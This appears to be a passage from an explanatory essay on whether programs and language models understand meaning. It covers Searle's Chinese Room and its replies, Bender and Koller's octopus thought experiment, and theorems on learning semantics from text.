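Critics have tried to make it less obvious that the pipes understand nothing by starting from a brain that does understand. In one version, a disease is destroying the neurons of a man called Otto. When the first neuron fails, surgeons replace it with an artificial one that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room. A light comes on whenever Otto's other neurons stimulate it, Searle follows the rules, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals as the old one would have. As the disease progresses, Searle runs more and more of Otto's brain, but Otto talks exactly as he always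 did. If he ends up understanding nothing, then either his understanding vanished with one particular neuron or it faded while he kept telling everyone he was fine. Zenon Pylyshyn made the same point against Searle in 1980, with integrated circuits instead of the radio link. On Searle's view, he argued, the patient would keep speaking but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

This result is uncomfortable for Searle, although he could accept it without contradicting himself. He can also partly avoid it by distinguishing Otto's artificial neurons from a simulation. They respond to real signals and release real neurotransmitters, so they are working replacements, in the way that an artificial heart really pumps blood. Searle had always allowed that a mind might run on different chemistry. A simulation of Otto's brain on a desktop computer, with no body and no other neurons to act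 on, is further removed from a biological brain.

Chalmers tries to justify that step with the principle that a simulation of something is also an instance of it if being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts affect one another. Digestion fails this test, since it depends on what happens to the food. Playing chess arguably passes, because Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper, and whatever we say about that person, a game of chess takes place. The simulated brain understands if understanding is like chess in this respect, but not if it is like digestion. People's reactions to the thought experiments about pipes and neurons mostly reflect which of these they already believe.

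Some researchers at Berkeley suggested waiting until engineers could build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle did not object to this, but he pointed out that they were no longer defending the claim that the right program is enough for understanding.

### The other minds reply

We judge that other people understand Chinese by how they behave. According to the other minds reply, if a computer behaves as they do, we should conclude that it understands Chinese too. Searle answered briefly that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He said that the room has the behaviour without the mental state.

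Searle is right that the other minds reply does not find a flaw in his argument. If the room is a real case of perfect answers without understanding, perfect answers are not proof of understanding. But in his brief response he doesn't say what else should count as evidence. Elsewhere in the article, he considers a robot that behaves just like a person and has a simulated human brain in its head. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind, but says we would stop once we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. He says we credit dogs and apes with minds because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

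Martians are the awkward case for Searle, since he thought they might have minds made of different stuff. We could not cite eyes and noses like ours as evidence that they understand. Suppose a Martian had been explaining a joke to us for an hour, and a scan then showed that its brain, looked at in a certain way, was carrying out a program. Searle believed that our own brains carry out programs too, so this discovery alone could not count against the Martian. We would have to know whether its brain also had the right causal powers, and nobody knows which powers those are.

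Some critics also argue from evolution. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a creature without understanding could behave just as well as one with it, selection could not have favoured understanding, and it would be unclear why we have it.

The puzzle is less serious than it looks. Bats fly without feathers, but that doesn't make it mysterious that birds have them. Natural selection can only act on the mechanisms that biology happens to supply, so understanding may be how brains produce intelligent behaviour even if a quite different mechanism could also produce it.

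### Can we trust the intuition?

Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle's argument depends on intuitions that certain entities do not think. Dennett called it an "intuition pump", a story that convinces people without giving them a good reason. Searle always denied this and insisted that he had a simple argument with premises. The two were still arguing in the 1990s, when Dennett complained in the *New York Review of Books* that Searle had never responded in detail to dozens of published criticisms, seven of them Dennett's own. Searle asked which of his three premises Dennett rejected.

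In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. But they reject his third axiom, that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it. They object that this axiom carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion and that he is in no position to know it is true.

They construct a parallel argument about light to show what is wrong. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their argument, an opponent takes a bar magnet into a dark room and waves it up and down. According to Maxwell this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so the opponent concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. The magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but the hand moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone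 to see them. The experiment may seem convincing to the person in the room, but it is not useful evidence about the nature of light.

Searle replied that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols have none. He argued that the physics of waves explains light, but there is nothing further to discover about the physics of 0s and 1s. He added that symbols have no fixed meaning. He could treat the symbols in the room as moves in a chess game, while someone looking through the window could treat them as predictions about the stock market. He asked which of these meanings the system was supposed to be giving off.

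Abstract symbols don't cause anything, but a computer running a program is a physical machine whose states cause one another. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument with a recipe. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot produce a cake. Searle replied that supporters of strong AI had themselves declared the physical medium irrelevant. They had, but they can still hold that the pattern of causes and effects matters, since different materials can share it. Searle's point about chess is harder to answer. Even if few chess games would fit a long Chinese conversation, we still need to explain why the symbols fit one subject rather than another, and critics disagree about the explanation.

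A few critics also doubt the man's claim that he doesn't understand Chinese, since someone might understand a language without being aware of it. This is possible, but there is little reason to believe it of a man who cannot pick out the word for hamburger. Cole attacks the intuition more effectively by reversing the story. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows that it is squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would wrongly find it absurd that all this squirting could add up to somebody who understands English.

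The Churchlands use the luminous room only to argue that we cannot settle whether symbol manipulation produces meaning by looking around the Chinese Room and seeing no understanding there. On that point, their argument is stronger than Searle's. The analogy does not show that symbol manipulation does produce meaning, just as waving a magnet in 1864 would not have shown what light is.

### Working a language model by hand

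Speed is the obvious difference between a bobbing magnet and a lamp, and several critics think it matters in the Chinese Room as well. The language model described earlier, with 100 billion parameters, needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. At one operation a second, with about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, the man would need

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years

to produce a single token. The real figure would be higher, since few people can multiply two long decimals in a second and the attention mechanism requires some extra arithmetic.

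The story about Nadia's soup and the question whether she enjoyed her dinner together come to about 50 tokens. The model has to process all of them before it begins to answer, and this would take the man over 300,000 years. The reply "No, the service was slow and the soup was cold" would take him about 70,000 more. Printed at 1,000 numbers to a page, the model's parameters would fill 200,000 volumes of 500 pages each. Memorising them, as Searle proposes, would take him about 3,200 years at one number per second.

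This weakens the intuition, because nobody has the relevant experience or can imagine having it. Searle's test was to ask what it would be like to do what the theory says minds do. A man who worked every second of an 80-year life would finish a little over 1 per cent of the computation for one token. When he says that he has noticed no understanding of Chinese, he is reporting on so small a part of the process that we should not expect him to notice any. A neuron that lived for a few microseconds of a conversation would be in a similar position.

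But the calculation does not show that the model understands, or even that the man is wrong to think he doesn't understand Chinese. If he lived for 400,000 years he would still be multiplying decimals, which seems an even worse way to learn Chinese than following rules about Chinese characters. The calculation therefore strengthens Searle's claim that the man would not understand, but it also makes the man's understanding a less plausible guide to anything else.

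Slowness alone does not rule out understanding either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly to deal with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. Maudlin disagreed, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The room also does not have to be slow. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the arithmetic perfectly, they could produce a token every 25 seconds. None of them would understand the story, and we would still have to ask whether the whole arrangement did.

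### Does a trained network escape the argument?

The Churchlands argued in 1990 that the Chinese Room argument did not apply to neural networks. They wrote that Searle had aimed it at machines that manipulate symbols by rule, whereas a network turns one pattern of numbers into another and may or may not learn to handle symbols. The philosopher Andy Clark argued similarly in 1991 that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants but a network might.

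Searle answered that his argument "applies to any computational system". He said that one man with a rulebook could do a network's computations, and so could a gymnasium full of English speakers, without anyone understanding Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron in their brains understands English either, and that a fair copy of a brain, with a person for every connection, would need 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought the reasonable default assumption was that such a crowd would think, though they did not claim this was certain.

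Copeland found a different problem in Searle's answer. Searle had warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing. By the same reasoning, a man who simulates a network might lack something that the network has. Searle can avoid this problem by claiming only that computation alone does not give the network understanding. This more modest claim still draws a conclusion about the computation from the man's ignorance.

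Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* renewed the dispute in 2026 by distinguishing thought experiments that depend on the structure of a situation from those that depend on a picture of how some machine works. The trolley problem, where someone must choose between one life and five, is of the first kind, since replacing the trolley with a self-driving car makes no difference to it. Kim argues that the Chinese Room is closer to the second kind, because it persuades us by having us picture a rulebook that is static and opaque. It is static in that somebody wrote its rules in advance, for symbols that bear no systematic relation to one another. It is opaque in that the man cannot tell whether a question is about emotions or geography.

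Kim thinks that neither feature fits current models. Training shapes their parameters, related words come to have related representations, and in some experiments a model's reports about its own states changed when researchers altered those states. Kim concludes that Searle's argument needs a new defence when people apply it to such systems, though these findings do not refute Searle or prove that models understand.

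The contrast is less sharp than Kim makes it. SAM's scripts already linked ordering to eating and eating to paying, so even the program Searle started from had connections among its symbols. And a language model's parameters don't usually change while it answers a question. They differ from SAM's scripts because a training procedure set them, but Searle could put that procedure in the room as well. Adjusting a parameter is more arithmetic, which the man could do without knowing what the numbers were for. Kim's analysis explains well why the original story is so persuasive, but it has to be combined with one of the older replies to answer Searle's argument.

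In *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, published in Nonzero, the journalist Robert Wright says that language models refute Searle's argument because training builds a map of meaning. The map consists of word vectors, which might place "rattlesnake" near "tiger" for deadliness but far from it for speed. The model uses this map to choose its words, and Wright finds nothing like it in the head or manuals of the man in Searle's room. Wright answers the objection that the map only relates words to other words by saying that many models now accept pictures, so a model "would know an apple if it met one on the street".

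But Searle never said that the manuals contained no such map. If the rulebook is a trained network, the map is somewhere among its 100 billion numbers, and the man still cannot read it. Wright can reply that the map belongs to the system and not to the man, but that is the systems reply. The picture of the apple reaches the model as a list of numbers, just as the television signals reached the man in the robot as symbols, so here Wright needs the robot reply. Wright also defines understanding as information processing that works broadly as it does in human brains, whether or not anyone experiences it. Researchers can investigate whether computers understand in this sense, but Searle would not have accepted the definition.

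Searle's defenders think his argument applies unchanged to language models. Catholic World Report's *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (2026), an essay by the scientist Robert Kurland, describes billions of parameters as a rulebook in another code and adds, "However big it is, it is still only a rulebook." Kurland is right that the argument covers any program, whoever or whatever wrote it. But he rejects the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules, and Copeland's objection to this move applies to a large rulebook as much as to a small one.

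Kurland also borrows an argument from the philosophers James Ross and Edward Feser that a computer does not even have syntax, since its switches stand for 0 and 1 only by convention. Searle came to a similar view in the 1990s, when he said that one could assign a computational interpretation to anything, even the molecules in a painted wall. But this view weakens the Chinese Room argument, because if computers have no syntax of their own, the machine is just a complicated physical system. We can then no longer use the axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics to work out what that system can or cannot do.

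Learning does make a difference to one of Searle's complaints. In 1980 he said that the only grounds for believing in a subsystem that understood Chinese were its correct answers and the existence of some program that produced them. Researchers can look for other grounds in a trained network by checking whether some part of it keeps track of who ordered the soup and whether it was cold, and whether altering that part changes the answer. If they find one, supporters of the systems reply will have evidence they lacked in 1980, though they will still have to explain why such a structure is about soup.

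## Can a system learn meaning if it is trained only on text?

Searle supposed that the answers coming out of the room were perfect, and he denied that anything inside understood them. A newer objection concerns how a system learns. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because its training data lack the necessary information. (NLU is natural language understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller are computational linguists, at the University of Washington and Saarland University.)

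Searle's argument applies to any program, including one that controls a robot, but Bender and Koller's applies only to systems that learn from text alone. The people who write the Chinese Room's rules may know Chinese and can build that knowledge into the rules, as Schank's students built knowledge of restaurants into SAM, but nobody does this for a language model. A system's behaviour can also count against Bender and Koller's argument, but not against Searle's, because they predict that a system trained only on text will sooner or later respond in a way that shows it doesn't understand.

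### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The objection builds on work by Harnad, the psychologist who accused Searle's critics of reading meanings into symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, first published in 1990, Harnad (1999) asks how symbols could mean something to the machine that handles them, and not only to the people who use it. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who speaks no Chinese can look up word after word but will find only more definitions in Chinese.

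Code-breakers and scholars of lost languages seem to work out meanings from text alone. Harnad attributes this to their having a first language and knowing a lot about the world. They can guess that a clay tablet lists sheep because they know what sheep are and why a palace would count them. Someone learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would have no such basis for guessing.

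Harnad's solution is to connect some words to what a machine can sense. A machine with senses could learn to tell horses from other animals and striped things from plain ones, and attach a name to each category. If it then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. Most words could get their meaning from other words in this way, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words the machine has learned through its senses.

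### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intents. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. M pairs Nadia's remark about the "unforgettable" evening with at least two intents, praise and complaint. The waiter understands her only if he recovers the complaint.

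Another relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. Bender and Koller do not commit to a theory of what s is, but they require that someone could check its truth against a model of the world. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener works back from e to s, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess i. This guess can take a lot of inference. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, someone says never to invite "two China trips" to the same party, and the listener has to realise that a China trip is a person who has recently been to China.

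A body of text contains expressions, but not their standing meanings (the meanings they keep in every context) or the intents people use them to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text has no way to learn how expressions relate to either.

People write sentences to express their intents, so the patterns in text depend partly on what the writers meant. Bender and Koller accept this and call text a projection of intents into form, but they say that reconstructing the intents from form alone is "hopeless". How much can be reconstructed depends on the projection. We can learn little about an object's shape from one shadow but a lot from many cast at different angles. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since tried to work out how much of a speaker's meaning text preserves.

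### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus called O taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

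At first A and O make small talk. A and B used to exchange trivial notes about their day, and O may well be able to continue this, because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks how B got on and what he would improve. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. It has noticed that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so it sends that. A may be satisfied with the reply, but according to Bender and Koller, only because she "does all the work in attributing meaning" to it.

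Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller expect that O would fail the test at this point, but in their story the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2 in the role of O. When they prompted it with the message about the bear and the sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a more helpful prompt, in which a survivalist begins to give advice. One of the five continuations included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 did no better with "Three plus five equals", which it completed with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text.

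### Java programs and a Thai library

The octopus has to think of good advice as well as learn English. To isolate the problem of meaning, Bender and Koller use programming languages, since people don't use code to hint or complain. They take the meaning of a Java program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do, and then asking it to run one. They also imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but say that is the point, because the unfairness shows what is missing from the training data.

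Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether another program returns the right result, such as 5 for add(2, 3). Bender and Koller accepted that this would be partial grounding, but said that a human developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. The claim that a developer is needed looks wrong. A model that works out the sum will predict the 5 better than one that does not, and training favours better predictions, so nobody has to tell the model what a unit test is. Tutorials also show programs next to their output, and current models can often predict what a short program will print.

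Java is a favourable case for learning from text, however, because the inputs and outputs of a program can themselves be text. Coconuts can't.

In 2023, Bender updated the octopus thought experiment with one set in the National Library of Thailand. She asks whether a visitor who knows no Thai could learn to understand it there, given unlimited time but only books that contain no pictures and no language other than Thai. The visitor might learn which strings of letters usually follow which, and even write passable new pages, without knowing what any of the text was about.

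A clever visitor to the library could probably work out some of the language. He could learn the numerals from page numbers, and he might guess that seven words that keep appearing in the same order are the days of the week. But he could use these clues only because he already knew about counting and weeks, which was Harnad's point about code-breakers. A language model starts without this knowledge. However, it can compare patterns across trillions of tokens, so how confused we imagine we would be in the library is a poor guide to what a training procedure could extract from the books.

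### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. The reader supplies the meaning, as with the octopus.

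The paper was mostly about harm. Bender (2026) lists its concerns in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture to humanities scholars. They include the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models, poorly documented data full of dominant and worse viewpoints, and text that misleads people. None of these concerns depends on whether a model understands meaning, because a model that understood every word could still use a great deal of electricity and repeat slurs.

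People still disagree about what the analogy claims. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the passage closely and calls the analogy increasingly contested. Much depends on the words "without any reference to meaning", which could mean that nobody gives the model any meanings during training. That is true of a model trained only to predict text. The words could also mean that the trained model has developed nothing that represents what the text is about. This second claim is about the inside of the network, so describing the training data can't establish it. "Haphazardly" is also a poor word for a process that gets long arguments and working programs right, although the final choice of each token often involves chance.

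### What happened to the prediction

Bender and Koller make the conceptual claim that O does not know what "coconut" means, however well it writes about coconuts, because it has no connection to them. They also predict that this lack of connection will cause O to fail a sensitive enough test. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an analysis of the debate, Bender says the point of the story is what O's input lacks, not whether O fools A. But the 2020 paper says that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words refer to.

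The specific parts of the prediction have mostly failed. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when given a few examples. A chat model in 2026 that is told about the bear will typically tell A to back away slowly rather than run, to make herself look large and to keep the sticks between herself and the animal. It will also discuss the catapult, and may ask how much the rope stretches. If A adds that she has only a fishing net and a broken telegraph key, it will adapt its advice.

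Most current chat models have trained on more than text, so their success doesn't cleanly test the prediction. Their answers about bears may also draw heavily on survival guides in the training data. But Bender and Koller gave a general reason for expecting failure, which was that people constantly have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is a good argument against a machine that looks up stored replies, but a neural network can handle new inputs, as GPT-3 did when it added pairs of numbers that were not in its examples.

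When O sends "Cool idea, great job!", A can supply all the meaning herself. But if O sends a workable design for a spear, it tells her something she didn't know, so she can't have supplied all the meaning. O's distance from the bear doesn't rule out understanding, because B is on another island and can't see the bear either. B differs from O because he has handled sticks before.

None of this refutes the conceptual claim. Bender and Koller could say that O gives life-saving advice without knowing what a bear is. They argued similarly about translation. They noted that programs were learning to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any paired sentences, and conceded that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. This is consistent, but if success at a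 task shows only that the task did not require meaning, then GPT-2's failures were not evidence that it lacked meaning.

### What a richer cable would carry

O hears only two people chatting, but language models train on encyclopedias, repair manuals, court records and arguments about physics, and many of these texts state facts about the world. If A and B had read an encyclopedia to each other, O would know that coconuts are hard, grow on palm trees and float, and that a rope can pull but not push. It could then work out that a coconut would make a better missile than a mango.

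Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because O can listen for as long as it likes, but the objection is about variety. O seems unable to give useful advice about the catapult largely because nobody on the cable has ever explained what a coconut is. More varied text would improve O's advice, so the objection seriously weakens the prediction. It weakens the conceptual claim less, because an explanation of "coconut" would use words like "hard" and "palm tree", which are also just words to O. Harnad's dictionary has the same problem, since it defines words only with other words.

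Critics also point out that blind and deaf people learn words for things they cannot perceive. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, used the writings of Helen Keller and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that no particular sense is necessary for developing concepts. Bender rejects the comparison with language models because, she says, Agüera y Arcas cannot show that these models are like people, with inner lives and relationships. She also says the analogy dehumanises blind and deafblind people by likening them, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human. She found the same argument in a comment that *Nature* published in February 2026.

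Her complaint is mainly moral, and we can accept it and still ask what the human cases show about words. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that she cannot feel a thing's colour. She may have learned all of this from what people say. But she has also held tomatoes, and talked about them with people who were holding them too. She learns "red" roughly as Harnad's machine learns "zebra", from other words that she has already connected to the world. Her case is good evidence that a word does not need its own sensory link, but not that a learner can do without any links at all, which is the situation of a model trained only on text.

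### Do images, feedback and tools change the argument?

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They say that a system trained on additional data could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They exempt even systems trained on reading comprehension tests, because somebody has marked how the questions, answers and passages relate. By this standard, even if we accept their definition of meaning, their argument does not cover most of the chat services people use in 2026, because the training data for those services contain more than form.

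Captioned images supply some of what O lacked. Bender and Koller said that O could not pick out which of several physical objects a word refers to. A model trained on captioned pictures can find the coconut in a photograph and can usually count the jumping dogs. Bender and Koller also said that a system that had learned the meaning of a human language could answer questions about pictures, so by their test these models have learned some of it. But a photograph does not show how heavy a coconut is or what someone hopes to achieve by mentioning one.

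Human feedback carries some information about intent. Suppose a user asks, "Can you summarise this letter?" and the model answers only "Yes". Raters will prefer a summary, and training then shifts the model towards what people want from such questions. Bender and Koller listed dialogues labelled for success among the data that might help. A rater's score is a weak signal of what a person wanted, since it also reflects politeness, length and the rater's mood, but the octopus received no such signal.

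Bender and Koller's argument about Java does not apply to a model that uses tools to run the programs it writes and then trains on the results, because that model has received the pairs of inputs and outputs they left out. Running code helps much less with learning the meaning of a word like "coconut".

Most models probably still get their knowledge of coconuts overwhelmingly from text, and a defender of the argument could answer that these additions are too small to matter. But if Harnad is right about zebras, a modest number of connected words can give meaning to many others.

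Bender and Koller's evidence from children suggests that pictures may not be enough either. In one study, babies learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a live experimenter but not from television or radio. Television shows pictures along with speech, so the babies who watched it lacked interaction rather than pictures. In another study, toddlers learned a new word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Bender and Koller infer that since children do not learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either". This inference is weak, because language models have learned to write fluent German from material that would teach a baby no German. The way children learn is evidently not the only way to learn a good deal about a language.

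### Bender's position in 2026

In her February 2026 lecture, Bender restates the octopus argument almost unchanged. She says that language models receive only form, and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. She also says that "the meaning is not in the text", and illustrates this with a Japanese sentence. Someone who knows only that its main words mean "teacher", "boy", "girl", "Pokémon" and "like" cannot tell who likes what. Grammar gives the conventional meaning, roughly that girls like Pokémon more than boys do, according to the teacher. The reader still has to work out why anyone would say so. In another example, a man wondering whether to take his umbrella asks a friend if it is raining. She says yes, but when he concludes that she thinks he should take it, she answers, "I didn't say that."

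The lecture emphasizes communication as a joint activity more than the 2020 paper did. People follow each other's attention and check that they have understood, and they imagine a mind behind a text even when its writer is absent. Bender says machines are not designed to be in relationships or to make meaning jointly. If meaning requires this kind of participation, a million captioned photographs will not supply that participation. Bender and Koller were more hopeful in 2020, when they called training on more kinds of data "an exciting avenue of research".

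Bender and Inie (2026) say in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that a chatbot "does not actually answer your questions" and cannot make mistakes. The claim about answering is right if answering requires wanting to tell somebody something. But in the more ordinary sense that most NLP researchers use, a program that correctly outputs that Nadia did not enjoy her dinner has answered the question of whether she enjoyed it.

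Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also criticises researchers for treating the variety of tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, as a sign of general ability. She says habits like this have led to widespread, unsupported claims of "natural language understanding". In 2020, she and Koller called SuperGLUE "a good step", arguing that a system that captures meaning should do well on many tasks. Models overtook the human baseline on SuperGLUE in early 2021. She may still be right that the scores prove little, since she and Koller had already warned that models can pass such tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

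## How much of a speaker's meaning can be recovered from text, mathematically?

Bender and Koller called it hopeless to reconstruct speakers' intents from form alone, but they relied mostly on thought experiments such as the octopus. Other researchers have since proved theorems about what an ideal reader could work out from text. Their results are mixed, largely because the theorems concern different kinds of meaning.

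### Learning from assertions

The unit tests that colleagues raised against Bender and Koller assert that two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked whether a learner could work out a language from such assertions. They define an expression's meaning as its value, so "2+6" means 8 in simple arithmetic. An expression's value may also depend on the text around it.

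Their learner gets more help than any language model. It can choose any two expressions and any context and ask an "assertion oracle", which is never wrong, whether the two have the same value there. A task that is impossible even with the oracle should also be impossible for a model that has only the assertions in ordinary text.

To "emulate" the language, the learner must give each expression a representation. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then be able to use any two representations to decide, without error, whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. For example, the representations of "2+6" and "4+4" must let the program determine that the two are equal, but they need not reveal that the value is 8.

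Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. They proved that a learner can emulate any such language. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries an oracle about whether each one has the same value as the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order to represent the target. For both "2+6" and "4+4", it stops at "8". The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the target expression itself, but it would be impractically slow for long expressions.

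Most languages people use are not strongly transparent, because what an expression refers to can depend on its context. In Python, x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another, and "she" refers to different people in different stories. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves this for natural language, using sentences in which two names for the same thing are not interchangeable. Suppose the waiter is the owner's son, but Nadia does not know this. "Nadia thinks the waiter was slow" can then be true while "Nadia thinks the owner's son was slow" is false. The proof doesn't rule out emulating English, since a weaker condition might be enough.

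### The secret number

Emulation can be impossible without strong transparency. Merrill and colleagues showed this with a family of short Python programs, each of which states a number n and prints whether it is less than M. M is a secret number, possibly infinite, that stays the same in every program. The learner must represent the comparison so that the second program can tell, for any n, whether it is true.

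Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 500 and n = 1,000,000, and the comparison is true each time. The learner must eventually stop asking and settle on a representation. If M is infinite, the comparison is true for every n. If M is 1,000,001, the comparison is false for n = 2,000,000, but the oracle gives the same three answers, so the learner settles on the same representation. That representation can't be right in both cases. More questions would not help, because some larger finite M would always fit the answers.

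The learner in this example could know everything about Python and still fail because it doesn't know M. A human programmer who didn't know M would fail too. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. They point out that the problem becomes easy if n has an upper limit. If n is at most a million, the learner can find what it needs in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

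The theorem therefore depends on requiring a learner to give perfect answers for unlimited numbers after finitely many questions. No human speaker meets a comparable standard for English. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result. They leave open what would change under a probabilistic standard. Their theorem refutes the idea that assertions are always enough to learn a language's semantics, but it gives little reason to think a model could not learn most of what ordinary sentences mean.

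### Reading entailment from probabilities

In 2022 Merrill and other co-authors proved a more encouraging theorem about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) with the sentence "I have two cats." People are unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. They might well continue with "One is orange." So how often one sentence follows another depends partly on what the two sentences mean.

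The theorem assumes speakers who follow a simplified version of Grice's maxims. Having said x, a speaker with beliefs w says y with probability

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp( i(y | x, w) − c(y) )

where i is the information y would give a listener and c is the cost of saying it, which is higher for long or complicated sentences. Such a speaker has no reason to say something that the listener can already infer. The test for whether x entails y is then

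score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability of a text in which y follows x, and $ marks the end of a text. If x entails y, the score is 0.

Suppose x is "The soup was cold and salty" and y is "The soup was cold". Suppose also that a text is 100 times as likely to end after x as to continue with y, and 100 times as likely to end after y as to repeat it. Adding y after x is then exactly as pointless as repeating y, and the score is log(0.01) − log(0.01) = 0. "The waiter was slow" would be much more useful to add after x. If the text is only 5 times as likely to end after x as to continue with that sentence, and 100 times as likely to end after that sentence as to repeat it, the score is log(0.2) − log(0.01), or about 3 with natural logarithms.

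An ideal language model, which gives the exact probability of every text, contains enough information to work out which sentences entail which, without anyone supplying their meanings. A score close to 0 is meant to indicate that sentence x entails sentence y, but according to a later correction to the theorem, the score can also be close to 0 when y nearly contradicts x.

A real corpus gives only estimates of these probabilities. By the 2022 calculation, estimating them for four-word sentences takes about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷ sentences, or ten million times GPT-3's training data. These figures assume that the probabilities are estimated by counting how often sentences occur. A neural network can need less text, but the test also requires p(yy), the probability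 that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in real text that a model could estimate p(yy) badly with little effect on its training loss.

The exact formula also holds only for speakers who never waste words. A more general proof from 2022 drops this assumption and requires only that different possible meanings lead to different probabilities for at least some text. Entailment then always leaves some trace in the probabilities, but the proof gives no method for finding it, and there may be no computable method.

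### The test on real models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-2, OPT, Vicuna and several Llama models, using four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailing pairs from the rest clearly better than chance, though far from perfectly. However, the theory predicted that the models would treat a sentence as a less likely continuation if it followed logically from the previous one. Such sentences instead tended to get higher scores, which means that the models treated them as more likely.

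The test with its sign reversed also beat a baseline that used only sentence lengths. Models that predicted text better generally did better on it, and one model's results improved during training. When the researchers fitted a small statistical model to find the best weights for the four log probabilities, the weights were mostly similar to those in the reversed formula.

Shared vocabulary might explain some of this, since an entailed sentence often repeats words from the one before, but it can't easily explain the results for passives. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen". Each continuation repeats one name from the original, yet the reversed test still tended to pick the right one. For sentences with "and" or "or", however, the original direction worked better. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", and the models gave the second sentence a relatively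 low probability of following the first.

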